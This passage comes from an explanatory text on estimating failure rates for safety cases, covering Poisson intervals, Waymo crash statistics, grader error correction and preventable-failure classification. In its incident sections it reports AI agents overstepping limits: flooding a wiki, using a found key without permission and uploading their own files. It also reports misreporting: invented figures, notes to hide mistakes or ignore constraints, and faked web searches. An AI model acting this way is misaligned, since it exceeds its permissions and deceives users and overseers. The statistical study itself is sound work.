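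The actual rate for those three months was lower, at about 0.53. The fleet had about 27 injury crashes, compared with the 38 expected if city rates had not changed. Chance could explain the difference, because the exact interval for a count of 27 runs from 18 to 39.

The remedy is to calculate a rate for each kind of use and then combine the rates with fixed weights, preferably taken from the operational profile in the safety case. Actuaries do this when they compare death rates between towns with different age structures. The result is less precise, because each separate rate is based on fewer failures.

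### Clusters

Failures that share a cause also make the usual interval too narrow. If 100 failures are independent, the 95% interval runs from 81 to 122. If they came from 10 faulty updates that each caused 10 failures, there were only 10 independent events. The interval for 10 events runs from 4.8 to 18.4, which means 48 to 184 failures, a range more than three times as wide as the first.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posts all belong to what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident". If that incident counts as one event, like the attack on Hugging Face, the interval runs from 0.03 to 5.6 such episodes over the same exposure. Treating the posts as independent would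 instead give 17,000 plus or minus about 260, a precision of 1.5%.

Analysts can check for clusters by comparing the variance of monthly counts with their average, since the two should be about equal for a Poisson process. Suppose a system has 24 failures in a year, with monthly counts of 0, 1, 0, 0, 14, 1, 0, 2, 0, 5, 1 and 0. The average is 2 and the variance is 16.4, about eight times as large. A common correction multiplies the width of the interval by the square root of that ratio, which is almost three here. The correction is rough, and it works only if the record already contains some clusters.

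Clustered failures are most misleading when the record shows no failures at all. For example, agents might average one failure per 1,000 hours but fail in bursts of 100, so that a burst starts only once in 100,000 hours on average. After 3,000 hours without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure-free 3,000 hours would be only 5% if failures were independent, but it is 97% with these bursts. The record does support a bound on how often bursts begin, but the operator would need another source for their size.

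### Waymo's rates

Waymo publishes enough data to apply all of this. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026 with no human driver in the car, in five metropolitan areas and excluding freeways. Waymo reports the percentage reduction in crashes relative to human drivers and the number of crashes avoided, from which the crash counts can be calculated. The intervals below are exact Poisson intervals and treat the human crash rate as known.

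| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

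Treating the human crash rate as known makes little difference here. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the random error comes from Waymo's much smaller number of crashes.

Waymo bases the human rate on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road. It then weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because people crash more in dense districts. The benchmark therefore changes when the fleet's mix of areas changes. For San Francisco it fell from 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in the March edition to 6.71 in the June edition, probably because Waymo's driving had spread to quieter areas. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

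The adjustment for unreported crashes matters more. Waymo assumes, from a federal estimate, that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, which raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 74% lies outside the interval of 79% to 85%, which accounts only for random variation. Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to put an interval on the correction and that under-reporting may differ between cities. The airbag comparison is more reliable on this point because it uses no correction. Any airbag crashes missing from police records would understate the human crash rate, and the reduction is still 82%.

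Some outcomes are still too rare to support firm conclusions. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three of its cities, meaning it recorded none, but the three results are not equally strong evidence.

| City | Miles, millions | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Waymo | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
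| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo (2026) cited Atlanta's record of no serious crashes when it announced its March figures, compared with 1.2 expected at the human rate. Even at that rate, there would have been a 30% chance of no serious crashes. The overall count of three serious crashes could also still rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

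Waymo doesn't publish a rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven enough to detect a difference from human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, with about a 20% chance of causing one or none. Waymo instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

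Waymo has claimed more than its data support. In September 2026 it said the data were "unequivocal" that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The 841 is the difference between 1,024 expected crashes and 183 actual ones, and Waymo says "at least" because each crash involves one or more injured people. But 841 is a central estimate of the crashes avoided, with a range of about 812 to 867 from chance alone. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 513.

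Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles, 94% fewer at 220 million, and 95% fewer at 271 million. Each later figure includes all the miles from the earlier ones, so the three results are not independent.

### Objections to the comparison

Some of the gap between Waymo's cars and the human average could come from old cars and drunk drivers. Newer cars do crash less, but car age seems to explain little of the gap. Waymo cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. A safety case that claims Waymo's cars are safer than those drivers would need other evidence.

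The recount by Teoh and colleagues showed that Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people in other vehicles and on the street, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as the reduction in injuries, empty cars can't be the main explanation for the injury reduction.

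Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Matching the human data to the same areas makes the comparison fair for those roads, but it gives no rate for others. None of Waymo's cities has much snow, for example. The rates in the tables above also omit harm without a collision. They include a car running into a stopped robotaxi, but not a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

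Independent researchers can check much of this, because Waymo publishes its mileage and the federal report number of each crash. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes when the fleet had driven 96 million miles. The crash it found most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in Austin, where a front wheel came off. Teoh and colleagues used their own threshold and found a 68% reduction, which is smaller than Waymo's figures. The size of the benefit is therefore open to argument, but Waymo's cars clearly reduce injuries and airbag deployments, at least on these streets.

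### Counts without exposure

Nothing comparable exists for language models and the agents built on them. The public record consists mostly of incident counts without the exposure data needed to calculate rates.

One source of incident data is the OECD's monitor, which gathers press articles about AI and labels each event an incident if it caused harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could. Its entry *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) concerns an experiment on deceptive behaviour in AI models, which the monitor classed as a hazard because nobody had been harmed. Such an entry is a reasonable warning, but it depends on journalists having covered the experiment. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the cause may be more failures, more use of AI or more reporters covering the subject.

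New laws will make reporting less dependent on the press. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under the Act. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law's text requires companies to report how much the systems were used over the period in which the incidents occurred. Regulators will be able to investigate individual incidents, but they will need to obtain the exposure separately to calculate a rate.

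OpenAI's disclosure of six incidents on 16 September 2026 lacks the data needed to calculate an incident rate. In one incident, a model looking for earnings figures used, without permission, a programming key it had found online, and invented the figures when it could not get them. In another, a model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite a web source. OpenAI cautioned that the six are individual examples and do not measure how often its systems misbehave, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

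The period covered by OpenAI's six disclosed incidents is unclear. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, gives it as roughly the past six months, while The Free Press Journal dates the earliest case to October, eleven months before the disclosure. The rate would be 12 incidents a year over six months, or between 6 and 7 a year over eleven. The figure of six also doesn't come from a rule for counting failures. One of the incidents consists of 27 separate notes in which an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its constraints.

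One figure in the disclosure does have a denominator. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that about 2% of the summaries the model wrote for its own later use contained notes telling it to hide mistakes or invent missing data. A risk model could include that rate as a probability per summary, but it would also need the share of such notes that led to a hidden error, and some reason to expect the same rate after deployment.

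OpenAI's new disclosure procedure will affect future incident counts. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, any employee can now flag a suspected incident, and OpenAI aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. By contrast, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident before outsiders found it. If OpenAI publishes 12 incidents in the next six months, that could mean its models have become less reliable, it is running more agents, or more employees are filing reports.

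Counts like these can still contradict a safety case. One confirmed incident is enough to refute an inability argument, and an unfamiliar kind of failure shows that the risk model lacks an event tree. Reported incidents also give a lower limit on the rate if exposure is known even roughly. Suppose a safety case assumes at most one unauthorised upload per million agent-hours, and the developer has disclosed six independent ones in a period when its agents ran for 2 million hours. The observed rate is 3 per million, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 1.1, so the assumption is probably wrong. Counting any unreported uploads would raise the estimate. If the developer had disclosed none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5 per million, but only if the developer had detected and disclosed every upload.

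## Missed failures and false alarms

Nobody can read every response from a language model with millions of users, so developers find most of the failures they record through a second model that grades responses or through user complaints. Both methods miss real failures and raise false alarms, so the recorded count can be higher or lower than the true number of failures.

User complaints are an unreliable way to detect failures. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). When Anthropic investigated new complaints in March 2026, neither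 its tests nor its staff's use of the model reproduced the faults at first. Users also can't report failures they don't notice, such as a convincing but invented search result.

Graders can cover far more responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Thinking to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. By the grader's count, 14 of the 20 kinds each occurred in fewer than 50 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. At such low rates, even a very accurate grader can raise false alarms more often than it catches real failures.

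### Correcting the count

A detector's sensitivity (Se) is the share of true failures that it flags. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of good responses that it leaves unflagged, so 1 − Sp is the false-alarm rate. If θ is the true failure rate, the share of all responses that the detector flags is

f = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives f = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives

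θ = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Its denominator must be positive, so the detector must flag a higher share of failures than of good responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes this as assuming that the judge, a common term for a grader, beats random guessing.

Suppose a grader flags 50 of every 100,000 responses, has a sensitivity of 0.8, and raises 30 false alarms per 100,000 good responses. Its specificity is then 0.9997, and

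θ = (0.0005 + 0.9997 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9997 − 1) = 0.0002 / 0.7997 ≈ 0.00025

or about 25 true failures per 100,000. The grader catches 20 of the 25, misses 5, and adds 30 false alarms. The raw count is therefore twice the true rate, and three out of five flags are wrong.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

An error in the sensitivity would change the estimate only slightly here, much less than an error in the false-alarm rate would. If the sensitivity were 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8, the estimate would be 29 or 22 per 100,000.

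| False alarms per 100,000 good responses | Estimated true failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 25 |
| 40 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 0 |
| 60 | −12.5 |

The negative failure rate in the last row is impossible, so it would mean that at least one input is wrong. But the specificity in that row is 99.94%, compared with 99.97% in the worked example, and few developers know their grader's specificity precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

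*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers, which GPT-5.4 had sorted into similar and not similar. The calibration set had 164 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, so it raised three false alarms. That may be adequate when similar pairs are common, but a set of 94 good examples is far too small when failures are rare. Even if there had been no false alarms among the 94, the rule of three would only put the false-alarm rate below about 3,200 per 100,000.

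The uncertainty in the correction has three sources: the graded responses, the good examples in the calibration set, and the failures in it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine them in a variance formula, which in the notation used here is

Var(θ) ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of graded responses, n₀ the number of good calibration examples and n₁ the number of failures among them. With 1,000,000 graded responses, 100,000 good examples and 200 failures, the 95% interval for the worked example is 25 ± 15 per 100,000. The good examples contribute about 85% of the variance, so grading ten times as many responses would barely narrow it.

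People can correct for false alarms with less work by reading only the flagged responses. A million responses produce about 500 flags. If people confirm 200 of them, the grader is catching 20 failures per 100,000 responses, and dividing by its sensitivity of 0.8 again gives 25. The interval shrinks to about 25 ± 4, and people read 500 responses instead of 100,000.

The formula for estimating the true failure rate only works if the automated check flags something. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With no flags, the formula gives a true failure rate of zero or less, whatever sensitivity the analyst assumes.

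The system's grader flagged suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But the company had connected the gate only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed checks, so none of the grader's notes counted. A developer therefore has to measure sensitivity over the whole path from a bad response to an entry in the failure count. The company's test conversations contained an unusually high share of the long, complicated orders that the gate handled worst, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use.

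### Estimating what the detector misses

The most direct way to estimate sensitivity is to audit a random sample of unflagged responses. In the worked example, about one unflagged response in 20,000 is a failure. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and find no failures, the grader could be missing up to 30 failures per 100,000 responses. It catches 20 per 100,000, so its sensitivity could be as low as 40%.

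If the grader gives each response a score, reviewers can improve their estimate by reading a larger share of the responses that scored just below the threshold for a flag. They then weight each failure they find by the inverse of its response's probability of being sampled. This won't help much with failures that the grader scored as perfectly good. Privacy rules can also restrict audits. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says that its controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported.

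An audit depends on reviewers recognising failures. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having two people independently mark defects in the same 80 conversations. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, including 8 that the first had also flagged. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

We can use overlaps like this to estimate how many failures both detectors missed. The first annotator found 8 of the second annotator's 9 defects, which suggests a sensitivity of 8/9. Since the first annotator found 15 defects in all, the estimated total is 15 ÷ (8/9), or about 17. Together they flagged 16, so they probably both missed about one. In general, if two detectors find A and B failures with C in common, the estimated total is A × B / C.

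The overlap method assumes that all the flags are genuine and that the detectors miss failures independently. Suppose there are 100 failures, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each of two graders catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 50, and they have 41 in common. The formula gives 61 failures instead of 100, and a sensitivity of 82% instead of 50%. Two graders built on the same model are especially likely to miss the same failures. A grader and a channel for user complaints make a better pair, but the formula will overestimate the total if they tend to catch different kinds of failure.

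In seeding, the developer inserts known failures and counts how many the detector finds, which avoids having to search for rare ones. The pharmacy chain, which logs 19 corrected doses a month, can use seeding to find out whether its pharmacists miss 1 wrong dose a month or 19. If they miss 19 a month, a random audit would need about 160,000 approved drafts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Instead, the chain could add 200 wrong drafts to the pharmacists' queue and withdraw any they approve before it reaches a patient. The pharmacists would miss about 10 of these if their true miss rate is 5%, and about 100 if it is 50%. If they miss 10, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 2.4% to 9.0%, which corresponds to between 0.5 and 1.9 missed wrong doses a month.

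That estimate is valid only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the chain seeded only tenfold doses, which pharmacists miss 1% of the time, it would conclude that about 0.2 wrong doses a month reach patients, when the real figure is 1. Pharmacists who know a test is under way may also read more carefully than usual.

Known failures can be used to test a detector meant to find new ones. GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit would have caught this behaviour before release. They regard the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because it concerns a single and fairly common behaviour. Yet their conclusion that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misbehaviour above about 3 per 100,000 depends on the assumption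 that the audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

### When the detector changes

A developer that improves its grader will usually record more failures. Suppose a developer uses a grader that catches 40% of failures in March and has replaced it by June with one that catches 80%, with negligible false alarms from either. The recorded rate rises from 40 to 88 per 100,000, so the system appears to have become more than twice as unreliable.

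To find out how much of the rise is real, the developer can run the new grader on a random sample of the March responses.

| Recorded failures per 100,000 | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| March responses | 40 | 80 |
| June responses | 44 | 88 |

Both columns rise by 10%, so the true rate rose from 100 to 110, and the new grader accounts for the rest of the increase. With a million responses from each month, the new grader would count 800 and 880 failures, and a difference of 80 is about the largest that chance could explain. The developer might therefore have no real deterioration to report.

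A developer that changes its grader can re-grade old responses only if it still has them. If privacy rules force it to delete them, it can run both graders side by side for a month before switching. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI's graders had changed since the company published GPT-5's scores on a set of difficult prompts, so OpenAI recalculated those scores before comparing them with later models' scores.

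Using the same grader for both periods is not always enough, because its accuracy may depend on the model it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two smaller models. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (1 for a perfect grader, 0 for guessing) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler found that applying one calibration to both models could make the more accurate model look clearly worse. Small models' answers to exam questions are very different from rare failures in deployment, but a developer that replaces its model should still remeasure the grader's sensitivity, even if it keeps the same grader.

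### Checking public conversations against production

Outside researchers cannot audit a developer's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public chats could substitute for OpenAI's private traffic. They used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free use of older OpenAI models. They had five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final response to each conversation. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the responses in 19 categories, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rate in each category with the rate in real ChatGPT traffic.

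Ninety-five percent of the WildChat rates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. If WildChat gives 20 failures per 100,000, the production rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 220. This range is too wide to test most numbers in a safety case, but it separates common failures from very rare ones because the rates in the study span four orders of magnitude. OpenAI's forecasts from its own recent traffic had errors a little over half as large.

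Errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outside researcher would normally have to, had a smaller effect, raising the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

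Sheahan and Carroll graded the WildChat responses and the production traffic in the same way, so their comparison is a good test of whether old public conversations can stand in for current use. However, it doesn't measure the grader's accuracy well. If the grader missed half of all failures in both sets, the two rates would still agree, but each would be half the true rate.

### Detector outputs in an event tree

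A detector can also look for conditions that make failure more likely, rather than for failures themselves. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues do this for image-recognition networks, which often fail on images unlike their training data. They use a detector to flag unfamiliar images during operation, correct the flagged share for the detector's errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula, and use the result as the probability at the first branch of an event tree.

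On one dataset, a network classified 94% of familiar images correctly but only about 25% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 flags 30% of the images in use. After correcting for the detector's errors, the estimated share of unfamiliar images is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.8 = 25%, and the expected accuracy is 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 77%. The operator can make this estimate without labeling the new images and update it as conditions change. Using a shorter window of recent images makes the estimate respond faster to change but also makes it less steady.

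Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also assigned costs to the branches for a system that finds polyps in images of the bowel. They used illustrative figures based on US medical costs: $635 for a correct detection and $6,735 for a missed polyp. Once about 40% of images were unfamiliar, the system without a detector cost more than having a clinician step in every time. When a detector passed suspicious images to a clinician, that point rose to about 90%.

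For the system without a detector, the tree substantially underestimated the cost when unfamiliar images were common. One likely reason is that it uses a single accuracy for all unfamiliar images, while the network's accuracy on images from three outside sources ranged from 33% to 74%. The method also assumes that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay constant. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested it on simulated streams of images, not in a working clinic. The method's accuracy estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. Errors of that size are tolerable for a network that misclassifies a quarter of its images, but even 1 percentage point is 40 times the failure rate of 25 per 100,000 in the language-model example.

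## Preventable and non-preventable failures

Once the pharmacy chain has a corrected count of wrong doses, its managers will want to know how many the chain could have stopped. A failure is preventable if a named party could have stopped it by taking a measure reasonably expected of that party. To apply this definition, reviewers have to decide which party and measure they mean, and what the party knew or should have known at the time.

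Suppose a manufacturer halves the strength of a tablet, the AI system works from an old list of strengths, and a patient gets half the prescribed dose. If the manufacturer announced the change and the chain's staff forgot to update the list, the chain could have prevented the failure. The AI model's developer could not have, because it never sees the list. If the manufacturer told nobody, the chain could not have prevented the failure either. After the failure, though, the chain would know that unannounced changes happen, and reviewers could reasonably expect it to check for them.

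Preventability differs from causation and fault. The old list, the draft based on it and the pharmacist's approval all contribute to the wrong dose, whether or not anyone could be expected to stop them. Fault is about who deserves blame. A pharmacist who skips a required check of the patient's address is at fault, but that check would not have revealed a wrong dose. A new employee who loads the wrong list because nobody trained him may deserve no blame, but training him could have prevented the failure.

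A failure is not "preventable" just because a perfect agent would have avoided it. A pharmacist who never got tired would catch every wrong dose, since the prescription and the draft are both on her screen. By that standard every missed error is preventable, so calling an error preventable would not help the pharmacy chain decide what to change.

### The nuclear Maintenance Rule

The most developed scheme for sorting failures in this way is the US nuclear Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65. In the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became concerned about how often faults in the conventional parts of nuclear plants upset or shut down reactors (Callan 1997, *Maintenance Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned*). Existing regulations did not cover most of that equipment. The NRC issued the rule in 1991, and it took effect in 1996. It covers safety equipment and other equipment that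 helps control an accident or whose failure could disable a safety system or shut down the reactor. In July 2026, the NRC proposed extensive revisions to Part 50 of its regulations, which contains the rule (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

The rule has two monitoring categories, named after its paragraphs. Under (a)(1), a plant monitors equipment against goals it sets itself and takes corrective action when the equipment misses them. Under (a)(2), it does not need such goals if it has shown that preventive maintenance keeps the equipment working. Most plants follow the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), which puts equipment with an acceptable record in (a)(2). The plant still sets performance criteria for this equipment, such as a maximum number of failures, and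 moves it to (a)(1) if poor maintenance makes it miss those criteria.

The guideline's central term is the "maintenance preventable functional failure". This is an unintended event or condition that the utility should have prevented by appropriate maintenance, and that leaves equipment unable to perform the function that brought it under the rule. The NRC's *Maintenance Rule Frequently Asked Questions* (2000) explains that a plant must also count a failure that its engineers discover by analysis, even if the equipment has not failed in use.

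| Preventable by maintenance | Not preventable by maintenance |
|---|---|
| Staff follow a wrong procedure, or carry out a correct one wrongly | A first failure due to the manufacturer's design or a flaw in the material |
| Nobody lubricates a part as often as it needs | An operator's error unrelated to maintenance |
| Other plants have had the same kind of failure, and timely maintenance could have stopped it here | The plant had decided to run the equipment until it failed |

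This scheme specifies everything the definition leaves open. The party is the utility, the measure is appropriate maintenance, and the relevant knowledge includes the experience of other plants. A utility therefore cannot plead ignorance of a fault already seen elsewhere in the industry, and a manufacturer's design flaw excuses only the first failure.

The NRC counts mistakes in buying, accepting, installing and first testing the equipment as maintenance errors. A failure counts as preventable if a technician disables a pump while testing it, but not if an operator makes the same mistake during routine operation. That boundary suits the rule's purpose, as chargeability does in defence contracts, but a safety case has to include both kinds of failure.

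Plant engineers classify a failure through a cause determination, which can be a quick assessment of an obvious cause or a formal root-cause analysis. They identify the cause, decide whether maintenance should have prevented the failure, and choose a correction. They also decide whether the failure could affect similar equipment and whether the failed equipment should move to (a)(1).

A repeat failure has the same maintenance-related cause as an earlier failure. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of a motor-operated valve that fails to close because someone installed its spring pack incorrectly. If the valve later fails for the same reason, the first correction did not work and the failure is a repeat, but a later failure caused by a badly installed set screw is not.

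After a repeat failure, the plant should set a goal for the equipment even if the total number of failures is still within the limit. The equipment can return to (a)(2) after three acceptable test periods of up to six months each, or two longer ones. It can also return if a documented assessment shows that engineers have found and corrected the cause.

### Trucks, drugs and disagreement between reviewers

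US trucking regulators consider a crash preventable if a driver with normal judgement and foresight could have foreseen it and avoided it without risking another kind of mishap. Trucking companies can ask the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to review certain types of crash, such as one in which another vehicle hits the truck from behind. If the agency finds the crash was not preventable, it leaves it out of the measure it uses to select companies for closer attention, but keeps it on the public record. Because companies choose which crashes to submit, and the truck driver could do little in many of the eligible types, the results do not show what share of all truck crashes is preventable. Waymo's published crash rates avoid this problem because they include crashes regardless of fault.

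In medicine, an adverse drug event is an injury caused by a drug. A rash from penicillin is preventable if the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, but nobody could be expected to prevent it in a patient with no known allergies who is taking the drug for the first time. *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Bates et al., 1995) classified 28% of 247 adverse drug events as preventable, and 42% of the serious and life-threatening ones.

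Reviewers often disagree about whether a failure was preventable. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001), 14 doctors reviewed 111 hospital deaths, completing 383 reviews in total. They rated about 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with the best care, but only 6% as probably or definitely preventable. The reliability between two reviewers was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement.

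The doctors had to estimate whether a sick patient would have survived under different care, which is harder than deciding whether an updated list would have stopped a wrong dose. The pharmacy chain's reviewers may therefore agree more often than the doctors did, but the chain should measure their agreement and allow for chance. Two reviewers who each label two-thirds of failures preventable at random will agree on (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 56%, of them.

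### Why a preventable-only count looks too good

The chain's safety case predicts that one wrong dose a month will get past the pharmacists. Suppose that six do in six months, as predicted, and reviewers investigate each one.

| What would have stopped the error | Could the chain have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Updating the list of tablet strengths | Yes |
| The same update, which staff promised after the first error but did not make | Yes (a repeat) |
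| A test that the chain's own procedures require after a software update | Yes |
| Keeping to the chain's limit on how many drafts a pharmacist checks per hour | Yes |
| Nothing known at the time: the model misread an abbreviation that had never caused trouble before | No |
| A warning from the developer that it had changed the model | No, but the developer could have |

If the chain compares only its four preventable errors with the six errors predicted in the safety case, its system looks a third safer than predicted. Chance could easily explain that gap over half a year. But if the pattern continued for three years, the chain would have 24 preventable errors against a prediction of 36. If the prediction were right, a count that low would occur only about 2% of the time, so managers might wrongly conclude that the system was safer than they had claimed. A total of 36 wrong doses would have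 reached patients, as the safety case predicted.

Leaving out the two errors that the chain could not have prevented also makes the estimate of harm too low. If 10% of missed errors cause serious harm, all six errors give 0.6 expected serious harms in half a year, while the four preventable ones give 0.4. The two omitted wrong doses were no less dangerous to the patients who received them.

Nuclear plants face the same mismatch, because their risk models tend to include all failures in service while some plants monitor only the preventable ones. A March 1997 bulletin reprinted by EPRI (2002), the US electricity industry's research institute, requires such plants to reduce the model's failure rate before comparing it with their count. The bulletin also tells plants to check that the model's rate includes errors by maintenance staff. If it doesn't, the plant's count will include failures that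 the model's rate omits, and the equipment will look less reliable than it is.

For the pharmacy, the adjusted prediction is

expected preventable errors = q × λ × T

where λ is the predicted rate of all errors reaching patients, T is the length of the period, and q is the share of errors that are preventable. With q = 2/3, the prediction for half a year is 2/3 × 1 × 6 = 4, which matches the count. If performance deteriorated and nine errors reached patients, six of them preventable, the unadjusted comparison would show six against six and raise no concern. The adjusted one would show six against four, the same 50% increase as in the full count.

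The chain has to estimate q from earlier data. If it uses the same half-year, with x preventable errors out of n, the predicted number of preventable errors is λT × x/n. Dividing the observed x by this prediction gives n/(λT), the ratio of all observed errors to all predicted errors. The classification cancels out, so the result is the same as comparing the full count with the safety case.

Earlier data are often too sparse to estimate q precisely. If the chain had only six past errors, four of them preventable, the 95% interval for q would run from 22% to 96%, and the prediction for the next half-year could be from 1.3 to 5.7. With 40 preventable errors out of 60, the prediction's range would narrow to about 3.2 to 4.7. The preventable share can also depend on severity, as it did in the hospitals that Bates and colleagues studied, so a value of q based on all errors may be wrong for the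 serious ones.

### Keeping two records

The chain can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping two records. It should use a record of all failures to test and update the risk estimate, because the safety case's claim covers all of them, and a record of preventable failures to judge how well it maintains and operates the system.

The second record is useful because the total can change for reasons outside the chain's control. If the total rises from six to nine while preventable errors stay at four, the chain's upkeep is probably no worse, and its managers should ask the developer what has changed. If the total stays at six and all six are now preventable, the safety case's prediction still holds, but the chain has become worse at following its procedures and an improvement elsewhere has kept the total from rising.

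In the second record, two of the six errors would still have reached patients even if the chain had taken every upkeep measure expected of it. If its safety target were one error in half a year, better upkeep alone would not be enough. The chain would need a different design, such as a second check on every draft, or a better model.

### Does classification invite excuses?

People who classify their own failures have a reason to call them unpreventable. After the first 18 Maintenance Rule inspections, Callan reported that some plants seemed reluctant to label failures as preventable, even though the NRC does not treat a preventable failure as a violation. This reluctance led to violations because the plants did not monitor equipment that the rule required them to monitor.

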